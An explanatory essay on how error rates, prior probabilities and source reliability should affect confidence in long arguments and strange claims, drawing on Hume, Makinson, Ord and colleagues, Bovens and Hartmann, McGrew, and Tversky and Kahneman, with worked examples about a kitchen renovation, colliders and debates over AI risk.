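Suppose each step of an argument has a 2% chance of containing a slip that its author didn't notice, and the slips are independent. The chance that 30 steps contain no slip is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

| Steps | No slip, at 2% per step | No slip, at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
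| 30 | 55% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

The conclusion of a 30-step argument can have a lower chance of being false than the argument's 45% chance of containing a slip, since some slips are harmless and there may be other routes to the conclusion. Suppose Ben is certain of the premises and gave the conclusion a probability of 0.3 before he heard the argument. If any slip would put him back at 0.3, his credence should be (0.55 × 1) + (0.45 × 0.3), or about 0.68.

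The number of steps matters much less once several people have looked for a mistake and found none. If Ben would catch nine slips out of ten and finds none, the chance that the 30 steps are free of slips rises from 55% to 94%. If a second reader as good as Ben also finds none, it rises to 99%, provided the two don't tend to miss the same slips.

Hume drew a much more radical conclusion. Once Ben has lowered his confidence to allow for his own fallibility, he should ask how well he judged that fallibility, and lower his confidence again. He must then correct that judgement too, and so on for ever, until nothing remains of the original probability. The philosopher David Stove called this "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", a verdict that *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes as extreme but not untypical.

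The regress fails for at least two reasons. First, a quantity can shrink for ever without approaching zero. If the first correction multiplies Ben's confidence by 0.9, the next by 0.99, the next by 0.999 and so on, his confidence never falls below 0.89 of its starting value. Second, the corrections needn't all lower his confidence. Schechter (2013), in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, observes that people have no general reason to think their credences are too high rather than too low. Ben's first correction may have been too large, in which case the next should raise his confidence.

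Hume didn't think that anyone could really believe the regress. He says people can't help forming judgements any more than they can help breathing. After one or two corrections, he thinks, the mind is strained and the ideas become faint, so later corrections have little influence. He thinks this happens with any demanding argument. In his view, reasoning that would convince us about history or politics barely affects us in metaphysics, even if we understand it perfectly, because the effort of following it interferes with belief. If he is right, part of the length discount comes from mental strain. Strain has some connection with error, since people make more mistakes when the reasoning is hard. But a reader who finds an argument tiring may keep doubting it long after others have checked it thoroughly.

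### Doubting the conclusion of a valid argument

Adams's theorem seemed to limit this kind of doubt, because it implies that the conclusion of a valid argument with a single premise is at least as probable as the premise. Many philosophers accept a similar principle, *closure*, which holds that if you are justified in believing one claim and competently deduce another from it, you are justified in believing the second.

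Schechter's counterexample is an extremely long chain of simple deductions, each of which starts from the result of the one before. You have excellent reason to believe the first statement, and in fact you make no mistakes. But you know you are prone to mistakes, so you should think it likely that you made one somewhere, and you shouldn't be confident of the last statement. Your rational confidence drops very slightly at each step. This is consistent with Adams's theorem because the theorem applies only if the argument is valid, and Ben isn't certain that it is.

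One objection, which Schechter adapts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that self-doubt should affect only your opinion of your reasoning, and that you can go on believing the conclusion if the reasoning was in fact good. Schechter answers with an example from another philosopher, Adam Elga. A pilot works out which way to turn, then learns that she is flying high enough that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the sufferer noticing. Her calculation is correct, but it would still be irresponsible for her to trust it without checking.

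It is harder to say how far her confidence should fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses the proposal that people's confidence should equal their expected reliability. Suppose two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, one by reasoning well and the other by reasoning badly, and both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On this proposal, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, which seems to give the better reasoner no credit for having understood the evidence. On a rival proposal, both should favour the conclusion the evidence supports, but the worse reasoner cannot know which one that is. Ben has the same difficulty with a long argument. He can learn from his record how often he is right when he finds no flaw, but not whether he is right this time.

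A person can expect an error without locating it. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems rational. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admits that this is unwelcome, since it means the author ought to change his mind about something.

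The conflict disappears if we describe the author's beliefs as credences. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent statements and he is 99.9% sure of each. The probability that they are all true is about 37%, so he can consistently be almost sure of each statement and still expect at least one to be false. For the same reason, it isn't evasive to say "I can't tell you which premise is wrong, but I expect one of them is".

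### When a flaw is likelier than the estimate

The chance of an undetected flaw matters most when an argument supports an extreme probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

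P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Ben used the same sum for alternative routes, but here A covers the reasoning as well as the premises. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be that the report was wrong.

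The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. A careful reader can catch errors in the calculations, but checking the arithmetic could not have corrected the physicist Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left the contribution of one form of lithium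 out of their model.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before physicists started a collider at Brookhaven in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

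The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets would be there to see the evidence. They corrected for the problem and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Their correction removed that flaw, but the new argument could have others.

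*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the larger collider, at CERN, would produce a disastrous black hole. If there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reasoning behind that number is flawed, the overall probability can be that low only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is below 10⁻³⁶. It is hard to see what could justify so much confidence about what would happen if our physics were mistaken. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that hardly helps us choose between Mangano's figure and, say, one in a million, because we would expect no disaster under either.

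Ord and colleagues recommend adding separate arguments. Mangano and a colleague had already done this in a written analysis of the black-hole risk. They argued that any black holes would quickly decay, then gave a second argument in case they didn't, and a third, based on the survival of dense stars, in case the second failed. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. A longer safety case can therefore be more reliable, if the extra length comes from independent arguments rather than more steps in the same one.

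Uncertainty about an argument can raise or lower an estimate. It usually raises an estimate close to zero, because almost any other probability is higher. The same formula lowers estimates close to 1. Suppose an argument concludes that a catastrophe is 95% likely, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. If he would put the probability at 5% without the argument, he should now put it at 77%. In both cases, the possibility of a flaw moves the estimate towards what the person would believe without the argument. People who doubt a long argument for danger because it might contain a mistake should therefore be just as careful with a long argument for safety.

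Looking for a flaw matters more when the stakes are high, even though high stakes don't make a flaw more likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws this lesson from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had dismissed warnings from engineers at the company that made its booster rockets. The bar for taking a warning seriously should fall as the possible harm grows. This rule concerns what to investigate, so Ben could follow it without changing his credence.

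### Being surer that the conclusion is false

Ben can also resist an argument by starting from its conclusion. The English philosopher G. E. Moore considered a sceptical argument that he attributed to Bertrand Russell. It had four assumptions and implied that Moore couldn't know that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Moore answered that he was more certain that he did know this than that any one of the assumptions was true, "let alone all four". McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that Moore doesn't try to say where Russell's argument goes wrong.

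The logic of this reply is sound. Lycan explains in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* that a valid argument shows only that you can't accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. To decide which of them to give up, you have to compare how plausible they are. Suppose Ben gives each of four premises a probability of 0.95 and their conclusion a probability of 0.1. By Adams's theorem, the conclusion's probability should be at least 0.8, so he has to change something. He can raise his credence in the conclusion, or he can keep it at 0.1 and accept that the premises are at most 10% likely to all be true.

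Critics say this reply begs the question, and sometimes it does. Lycan discusses an example that the philosopher Barry Stroud devised against Moore. A duke has been murdered in a country house. A detective's apprentice gets a list of the people in the house, rules out all but the butler, and announces that the butler did it. The detective objects that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't answer "You're wrong, because I know the butler did it", since all his confidence came from the list.

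The apprentice's mistake suggests that Ben can test his doubt by asking whether he would still be surer that the conclusion is false if he set aside everything the argument gives him reason to doubt. Suppose the builder told Ben this morning that he is moving to Spain in November, so Ben is sure Ana's kitchen won't be ready by Christmas. Ben can reject her argument before deciding which premise is false. But if he is sure only because building projects always overrun, and Ana has just shown him why this one is different, he needs to respond to what she showed him.

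Lycan thinks Moore passes. One of Moore's targets was the claim that time is unreal, which implies that he didn't have breakfast before lunch. Moore remembers having breakfast first, as he always does. The argument against him relies on an abstract premise about the nature of pastness and futurity, for which its defender offered no evidence. Lycan grants that evidence can overturn common sense, as it did when people discovered that the Earth moves, but he thinks a bare philosophical premise never should. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes this and criticises the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones.

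We can't settle the comparison by confidence alone, because wishful thinking often makes people confident. McPherson suggests also looking at indirect evidence, such as how many of our other beliefs would have to change and whether someone can explain away our confidence. The test of setting things aside has limits too. Schoenfield (2022) describes doubting a belief as examining how things look from a perspective that leaves the belief out, but argues that we can't determine when to defer to that perspective through reasoning aimed at truth.

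People who doubt a forecast rarely have evidence as strong as a memory of eating breakfast. Someone might be sure that AI will never destroy humanity, because no technology has done so yet. The usual argument for the danger includes the claim that machines more capable than people would be unlike earlier technologies. That claim may be false, but the record of earlier technologies alone can't refute it. The doubter has a stronger case if they also have reasons to expect that people would notice the danger and stop it, because those reasons don't depend on the record.

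### Arguments that people went looking for

An argument can also pass every check and still be weak evidence because of how it reached the listener. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other eccentric historians, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. At least some of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and went back to trusting academic historians.

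Alexander notes that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true claims, a convincing argument is no evidence. How far to update depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose Ben gives a claim a probability of 0.1, and 90% of true claims in the field have a convincing argument in their favour. After hearing a convincing argument for the claim, he should stay at 0.1 if 90% of false claims have one too, move to 0.25 if 30% do, and move to 0.67 if only 5% do. An expert who recognises most bad arguments should therefore respond more than a beginner to an argument they find convincing.

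Alexander thinks the policy suits most people most of the time, though he follows it himself only on notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. But someone who ignores every strange argument will also ignore the correct ones, and in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the strange claim. He is glad that a few people never learn the habit, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

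People also look harder for arguments that support what they already believe. Ana badly wants her kitchen by Christmas, so she will show Ben any encouraging document she can find. Suppose she would find a strong one 80% of the time if the kitchen were going to be ready, and 30% of the time if it weren't. If Ben starts out 50% confident that it will be ready and she shows him a strong document, he should move to 73%. He would become too confident if he forgot how hard she had searched. If all she can produce is a text from the builder saying "should be fine", he should fall to 22%. The text is mildly encouraging in itself, but if the kitchen were on schedule, Ana would probably have found something better. Ben can conclude this without suspecting her of dishonesty.

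The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries about a similar effect in the debate over AI. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he says that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no comparable community has put as much effort into arguments against it. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. Believers can then win most of their debates, as a well-prepared Christian apologist might, even if the best objections have never been written down.

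This would explain why one side seems to have better arguments, but it doesn't show that the side is wrong. Biologists also had prepared answers to every creationist objection, and the biologists were right. Selection matters less once a debate has gone on for decades and both sides have looked for the arguments they were missing. A newspaper reader who has read only dismissive columns about AI has also seen a selected sample. Sempere draws a moderate conclusion. He objects to estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but his own estimate is around 10%.

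### Long chains built on vague concepts

Sempere also worries about chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. His example is the argument that a land value tax does no economic damage because the supply of land is fixed, so the tax can't discourage anyone from producing land. Each step sounds right, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth apart from its buildings and improvements, and the tax may do damage at that stage.

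Vague concepts can make a chain of reasoning fail even when every premise is true in some sense. Councils sometimes approve a project in outline first and in detail later. Ana's first premise, that the council will approve the plans by September, may be true of outline approval. Her second, that the builder will start once the council approves, may be true only of detailed approval. Ben could reasonably agree with each premise when he hears it, but Ana's conclusion about the kitchen would still not follow. A word is more likely to change meaning in a longer chain, and a reader who checks one step at a time can easily miss the change.

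Sempere sees this risk in forecasts about "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. A system might meet some precise definition of the term and still change the world less than the later steps of the argument assume. Another argument may be correct about arbitrarily powerful systems but be of little use for predicting what the next ones will do. He suggests asking what probability the model gives, whether its concepts are solid enough to support the chain, and how likely the outcome is if they aren't. The answers can be combined using Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose a model gives 80%, and Ben thinks there is an even chance that its concepts hold up. If he would put the probability at 5% when they don't, his overall estimate is about 43%.

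The objection is strongest when the critic can point to the word whose meaning shifts. Almost every concept is somewhat vague, including those in arguments that AI is safe, so Ben can't use vagueness alone to decide which conclusion to doubt.

### Which claims need extensive support

All these calculations depend on what the listener believed beforehand, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people often choose these prior probabilities too casually. He has criticised arguments about the far future that rely on a "time of perils", the idea that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Some defenders of these arguments say that even a 1% chance that this is true would make reducing today's risks enormously valuable. Thorstad replies that giving a non-trivial probability to a strong and "antecedently implausible"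 claim requires extensive argument, even if the number sounds modest.

Part of his case is hard to dispute. There are endless strange stories about the future, and if they exclude one another, at most a hundred can have a probability of 1%, and most must have far less. A listener who gives 1% to every odd claim, out of what feels like humility, will have credences that add up to more than 1.

But people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. One critic of Thorstad finds it far more implausible to be confident about the limits of technology centuries from now. If each side insists that the other must supply the extensive argument, neither gives the other a reason to change its view. Suppose two people hear an argument and agree that it is 20 times as likely to exist if its conclusion is true as if it is false. If one of them initially gave the conclusion a 1 in 1,000 chance,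 that person should now give it 2%. If the other gave it a 1 in 5 chance, that person should now give it 83%. Neither has made a mistake in responding to the argument, so going over its premises again won't make them agree.

They can still argue about what starting probability is reasonable. In the debate over Thorstad's demand, people compared the time of perils with a deliberately silly rival, a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to carols. Both are unproven, but the time of perils deserves a higher starting probability. The carols story is much more specific, and hardly anyone wants it to happen, whereas most people want to avoid disasters and are likely to work towards a safer world. Considerations like these don't yield an exact number, but two people who disagree about the time of perils can both accept them.

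## What an unfamiliar claim implies about its source

Ben could check some of Ana's premises by looking at the council's timetable or the builder's diary. But often a listener has only the speaker's word for a premise. If the premise is strange, the listener has to decide both how much to believe it and how much to trust the speaker.

Suppose Ana's house is old, and a new neighbour called Frank says he is an expert on the history of the street. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that there is a well under Ana's kitchen, but when he asks Frank, Frank says there is one. Ben now has some reason to believe there is a well and some reason to doubt that Frank is an expert.

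### Trust after one unlikely claim

In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) set out a simple model of this problem, which they also applied to witnesses. A source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one says yes with a fixed probability, a, whether or not the claim is true.

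Suppose Ben is 80% confident that Frank is reliable, and thinks an unreliable Frank would say yes half the time. In 1,000 cases like this one, Frank is reliable in 800. There is a well in 80 of those, and he says yes only in those 80. He is unreliable in the other 200 cases and says yes in 100 of them. Frank is therefore reliable in 80 of the 180 cases where he says yes, so Ben's confidence in him should fall from 80% to 44%. There is a well in all 80 of those cases and in 10 of the other 100, or 90 out of 180, so Ben's credence in the well should rise from 10% to 50%.

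In symbols, let r be Ben's initial trust, meaning his credence that Frank is reliable, and let h be his initial credence in the well. Frank can say yes because he is reliable and there is a well, which has probability rh, or because he is unreliable and happens to say yes, which has probability (1 − r)a. Ben's new trust is the share of that total in which Frank is reliable:

P(reliable | yes) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

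His new credence in the well is the share in which there is a well:

P(well | yes) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (rh + (1 − r)a)

The same result is easier to use as odds. Each yes multiplies the odds that Frank is reliable by h/a. Here h/a is 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:5. Trust falls whenever the claim is less likely to be true (h) than an unreliable speaker is to make it (a).

### Three unlikely claims

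Ben also asks whether the roof beams came from a ship and whether a famous poet once rented the attic. He gives each a 10% chance of being true, and they are unrelated to each other and to the well. Frank says yes to both.

| Unlikely claims so far | Trust in Frank | Credence in the well | Credence in all the claims so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
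| 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Ben now thinks Frank is almost certainly unreliable, though he hasn't caught Frank in a mistake or learned anything new about the well itself. He therefore gives Frank's word very little weight, and his confidence in the claim about the well returns almost to 10%.

This discount for many unusual premises is rational, and it is larger than multiplication alone would justify. If three different strangers had each made one of the claims, Ben would give each claim a probability of 0.5 and all three together 0.125. When one stranger makes all three, he should give each about 0.13 and all three together about 0.03. The discount applies only to premises that Ben accepts on Frank's word. If Frank had shown him a photograph of the well, Ben could have judged the photograph.

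The philosopher Robert Fogelin illustrates the same reaction with a man called Henry, who tells one mildly surprising story after another about meeting celebrities. Eventually his listeners stop believing any of the stories, including the first.

Ben also has to go back and lower his credence in the first claim. If he revised only his trust as he went along, he would end up with a credence of 0.5 in the claim about the well and 0.13 in the claim about the poet, only because he asked about the well first. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, criticise step-by-step updating for this kind of dependence on order, though they concede that real people can hardly avoid it.

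Additional evidence for a conclusion can make it less probable if all the evidence comes from one doubtful source. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that smugglers once used a house and a 50% chance that Frank is reliable. If smugglers did use it, there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden cupboard and a separate 20% chance that it has a tunnel. If they didn't, each chance is 5%. When Frank reports the cupboard, Ben's credence that smugglers used the house should rise to 0.56. When Frank also reports the tunnel, it should fall to 0.53. Bovens and Hartmann prove that this can happen when the source is probably unreliable, an unreliable source would often say yes, and the evidence would be rare even if the hypothesis were true.

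### When the claims stand or fall together

Now suppose Ben's three questions are about a well, a bricked-up cellar and a wide loading door behind the plaster. He knows that the house has all three if it was once a brewery and none of them if it wasn't, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that it was. Frank again answers yes to all three questions.

The probability that Frank is reliable and all three claims are true is now 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, instead of 0.8 × 0.1³, or 0.0008. The probability that Frank is unreliable and says yes three times by luck is still 0.2 × 0.5³, or 0.025. Ben's trust in Frank should therefore be 0.08/0.105, or about 0.76, and his credence in the brewery about 0.79. Each claim is as strange as before, but Ben has to accept only one unlikely thing to believe all three, and three random answers would rarely fit together so well.

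This recovery depends on the assumption that Frank, if he is unreliable, answers each question separately and at random. People who are wrong usually have reasons for their answers, unlike a thermometer with a loose wire, which might give random readings. Frank may have confused Ana's house with a real brewery three doors away. He would then say yes to the well, the cellar and the loading door, and his answers would all fit together.

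Suppose an unreliable Frank has a 50% chance of holding this mistaken picture and otherwise says no to everything. The probability that he is unreliable and says yes three times is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Ben's trust in Frank should be 0.08/0.18, or 0.44 again, and he should assign the brewery claim a probability of 0.5. Ben learned nothing from the second and third answers, because anyone who gave the first would have given the other two.

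If an unreliable Frank would say yes to anything, Ben should trust him even less. An essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes such a model by Claveau (2013), in which a biased source always gives positive reports. Ben's trust in Frank would then fall to 0.29, even though the claims are either all true or all false.

The consistency of a set of strange premises is therefore good evidence in the speaker's favor only if a mistaken speaker would probably have been inconsistent. Ben can test this by asking questions whose answers can't be worked out from the brewery story. If Frank can name the last brewer and the year the business closed, and both answers match the town records, he probably hasn't just inferred the whole story from one mistake.

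### How often mistaken people say such things

How much an unlikely claim should lower trust in its source also depends on how likely a mistaken source would be to make that particular claim. Lydia McGrew's *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025) considers a witness who has a 75% chance of being right and announces that ticket 1 has won a fair lottery with 100 tickets. The claim had a 1% chance of being true, but listeners have no reason to lower their trust, because a mistaken witness would have been no more likely to name ticket 1 than any other ticket. The probability that ticket 1 won therefore rises from 1% to 75%.

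McGrew distinguishes claims that are improbable only because they are detailed from claims that are improbable "by type". If someone says she met a neighbour called June walking a collie called Daisy, those exact details were very unlikely in advance, but so were the details of any other walk. If she says Daisy was an elephant, her listeners have a reason to doubt her, because elephants are much rarer in streets than dogs.

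Ben should therefore ask whether people who are wrong about old houses report wells more often than old houses have them. A value of 0.5 for a is plausible because he asked Frank a yes-or-no question. If Frank had brought up the well himself, 0.5 would be far too high, since an unreliable Frank could have told many other stories. But a reliable Frank would also have had many other facts to choose from. Ben would then have to compare how often reliable and unreliable neighbours volunteer a story like this, and he may know little about either.

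An odd claim can be more convincing than an ordinary one if several people make it independently. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two witnesses who have never spoken to each other pick the same person out of a group of equally likely suspects, and each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable. With 10 suspects, the probability that they are right is 0.93. With 100 suspects it is 0.99, although each suspect was ten times less likely to be guilty beforehand. The probability rises because two unreliable witnesses are less likely to pick the same person by chance from a larger group.

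McGrew also objects that the model allows only two types of source, one that is always right and one that answers at random. Few real witnesses fit either type, since people who misremember or lie still usually say something connected with the truth. Merdes and colleagues accept that the model doesn't describe how people really speak, but defend it as a minimal picture of what a listener knows about a stranger. The three-claim result still holds if a reliable Frank is right 95% of the time instead of always. Ben's trust after three unrelated unlikely claims is then about 0.08 instead of 0.03.

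### Sources that are worse than random

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, Frank is useless at worst, so his yes can never make the well less likely than it was before he spoke. The philosophers Olsson and Angere propose a different model, in which a source's reliability ranges from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). Listeners should take a yes from anyone below 0.5 as evidence for no. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), an experimental study of whether people judge sources by what they say, gives the example of a used-car dealer. If he says one car is better than another, a customer may conclude that it's worse.

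The listener spreads their credence over all the possible reliabilities. If M is the average of that spread, their credence in a claim after a yes is

P(claim | yes) = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

Each report also shifts the listener's spread, towards higher reliabilities if they expected the claim and towards lower ones if they didn't. Suppose Ben's spread favours the higher values and its average, M, is 0.67. When Frank says yes about the well, Ben's credence in it rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and M falls to 0.55. When Frank says yes about the ship's beams, M falls to 0.45. Frank then says that a poet rented the attic, and Ben's credence in that claim falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

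The two models therefore support different reactions to a speaker with many strange premises. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, Ben should nearly ignore Frank. In Olsson and Angere's, he may believe the opposite of what Frank tells him. Ben would need a good reason to believe the opposite, because a speaker has to track the truth quite well to be wrong more often than chance. Dealers who want to sell their worst cars can be wrong that often, but a merely confused neighbour probably can't.

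### How judging sources by one's own beliefs can entrench error

The main objection to both models is that Ben judges Frank's reliability without knowing whether Frank's claims are true. Suppose the house really has a well, beams from a ship and a poet in its past. Frank has then told the truth three times, but Ben's trust in him has fallen from 0.8 to 0.03. If Frank had instead told Ben three falsehoods that Ben thought were 90% likely, Ben's trust would have risen to 0.96.

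Two listeners who start with different beliefs can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same speaker. Ana grew up with stories about the house and gives each of Frank's three claims 90%. After hearing him, her trust is 0.96 and Ben's is 0.03. Frank then says that the house next door has been the subject of planning disputes, a claim to which both had given 50%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, Ana moves to 98% and Ben to 52%. They now disagree about a claim they used to agree on, even though both followed the rules.

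McGrew warns against using such results to excuse *confirmation bias*, the habit of believing whatever fits one's existing views. A surprising report can lower a listener's trust in the speaker and still make the claim much more probable than it was, as Frank's first answer did. A listener who concludes only that the speaker is unreliable has ignored the report's support for the claim.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) reports simulations that tested whether this way of judging sources leads to accurate beliefs. Merdes and colleagues later added agents that followed a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model. Each agent began with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and received ten reports about it from one source. Some agents started with an average trust of about two thirds and revised it after every report, while others kept their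 trust at 0.66. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and ran every combination of settings 1,000 times.

The agents that revised their trust were about as accurate as the agents that never did. None of the agents coped with a consistent liar. An agent that starts with some trust comes to believe the first lies, and then treats further lies as evidence that the source is reliable.

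When agents knew how often claims of that kind were true, those who revised their trust using Olsson and Angere's model did noticeably better against sources that were usually wrong. But when almost all such claims were true, or almost all were false, these agents did worse with highly reliable sources than agents with fixed trust, because they relied so heavily on their expectations that they nearly ignored the reports. Ben has a better basis for judging Frank if his 10% for the well comes from a survey of local houses than if it comes from a feeling that wells are odd, but even with the survey he can miss the rare house that has one.

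In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) put similar agents into networks of 30, 60 or 90. Each agent began with a degree of belief of 0.5 in a single claim. Over 50 time steps, the agents occasionally received evidence from the world that was accurate 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and those that had become confident sometimes told their neighbours what they believed. Every agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated, so the researchers could separate the effect of communication from that of the evidence.

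Agents that revised their trust were again about as accurate as agents that didn't, but the two kinds differed a good deal in polarisation. The researchers called a network polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Among shadows, which never communicated, some groups that revised their trust polarised, but no groups with fixed trust did. Communication increased polarisation for both kinds of agent, and more so in larger networks.

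A larger group has more chances to include an extremist on each side, but this doesn't seem to explain the effect of size. The shadows with fixed trust didn't polarise more in larger groups, and the pattern also held when Hahn and colleagues measured the widest gap between agents' credences instead. Communication mattered far more than revising trust. The agents treated their neighbours' statements as independent evidence, so they could count the same observation several times when it reached them by different routes.

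These agents started with no opinion and heard repeated reports about one claim, so the simulations don't reproduce Ben's conversation with a stranger who makes several odd claims. They do show that his method can divide people who all want the truth, without making them more accurate on average.

### Checks that don't depend on the disputed claim

Ben can avoid much of this trouble by testing Frank's reliability in some other way. He might ask Frank ten questions about the street whose answers he already knows. An unreliable Frank would get each one right half the time, so every correct answer doubles the odds that he is reliable. After the three unrelated unlikely claims, those odds were about 1 to 31. Five correct answers would bring Ben's trust back to about 0.51, and ten would raise it to 0.97. He should then be about 97% confident of the well, which he had thought only 13% likely. Bovens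 and Hartmann describe archaeologists testing a new dating technique in the same way, on objects with their dates carved into them.

Ben could also look under the floor. If he finds the well, his trust in Frank rises from 0.03 to 0.24, and his credence in each of Frank's claims about the ship's beams and the poet rises from 0.13 to 0.32. Confirming one surprising claim makes a speaker's other surprising claims more believable, although here they remain unlikely.

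A second witness helps if she is independent. Suppose Frank has mentioned only the well, so Ben's trust in him is 0.44. Another neighbour, Grace, whom Ben trusts at 0.8, has not talked to Frank but also says there is a well. Ben's credence in the well rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and his trust in Frank returns to 0.8. But if Grace were a doubtful source who agreed with Frank about a whole series of implausible things, their agreement could lower Ben's trust in both of them, as Bovens and Hartmann show.

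Knowing a speaker's motives can matter just as much. In another of McGrew's lotteries, the announcer's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her to make her name it. Normally, there is about a 75% chance that she is telling the truth. That falls to 8% if she announces ticket 1 and rises to 83% if she announces ticket 2, against her own interest. Each ticket had the same 1% chance of winning, so the whole difference comes from what listeners know about her.

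Such checks aren't always available. A trial witness may testify about a single event, and nobody can check her earlier statements about it against what happened. A good record on one subject may also be weak evidence of reliability on another. Frank's ten correct answers about the street are a good reason to believe him about the well, but a much weaker reason to believe him about what Ana's house will be worth in 2050.

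## Experiments on conjunctions, unfamiliar claims and sources

Ben multiplied his credences in Ana's four premises and ended up doubting her kitchen plan. Most people don't multiply, and when experimenters ask them for the probability that several likely events will all happen, their estimates are usually too high.

### Bets on runs of marbles

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe the choices in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973). One bet paid out if a person drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if the person drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. A significant majority preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was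 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, against 0.50 for the single draw. A third bet paid out if at least one of seven draws was red, from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the single draw to this bet, although the chance of winning it was about 0.52.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to *anchoring*, which means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. Someone who starts from the 90% chance of one red marble lowers it too little for the seven draws, and someone who starts from 10% raises it too little. High-school students made a similar error when they had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The right answer is 40,320, but their median estimate was 512. Another group, shown the same numbers with the largest first, gave a median of 2,250.

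Anchoring makes people too hopeful about plans like Ana's, which work only if every step works. It also makes them underestimate how likely a machine with many essential parts is to break down, since the failure of any one part is enough. If people make the same mistake with arguments as with marbles, they will be too easily convinced of a danger that requires a chain of events, and too slow to accept one that could come about in many separate ways.

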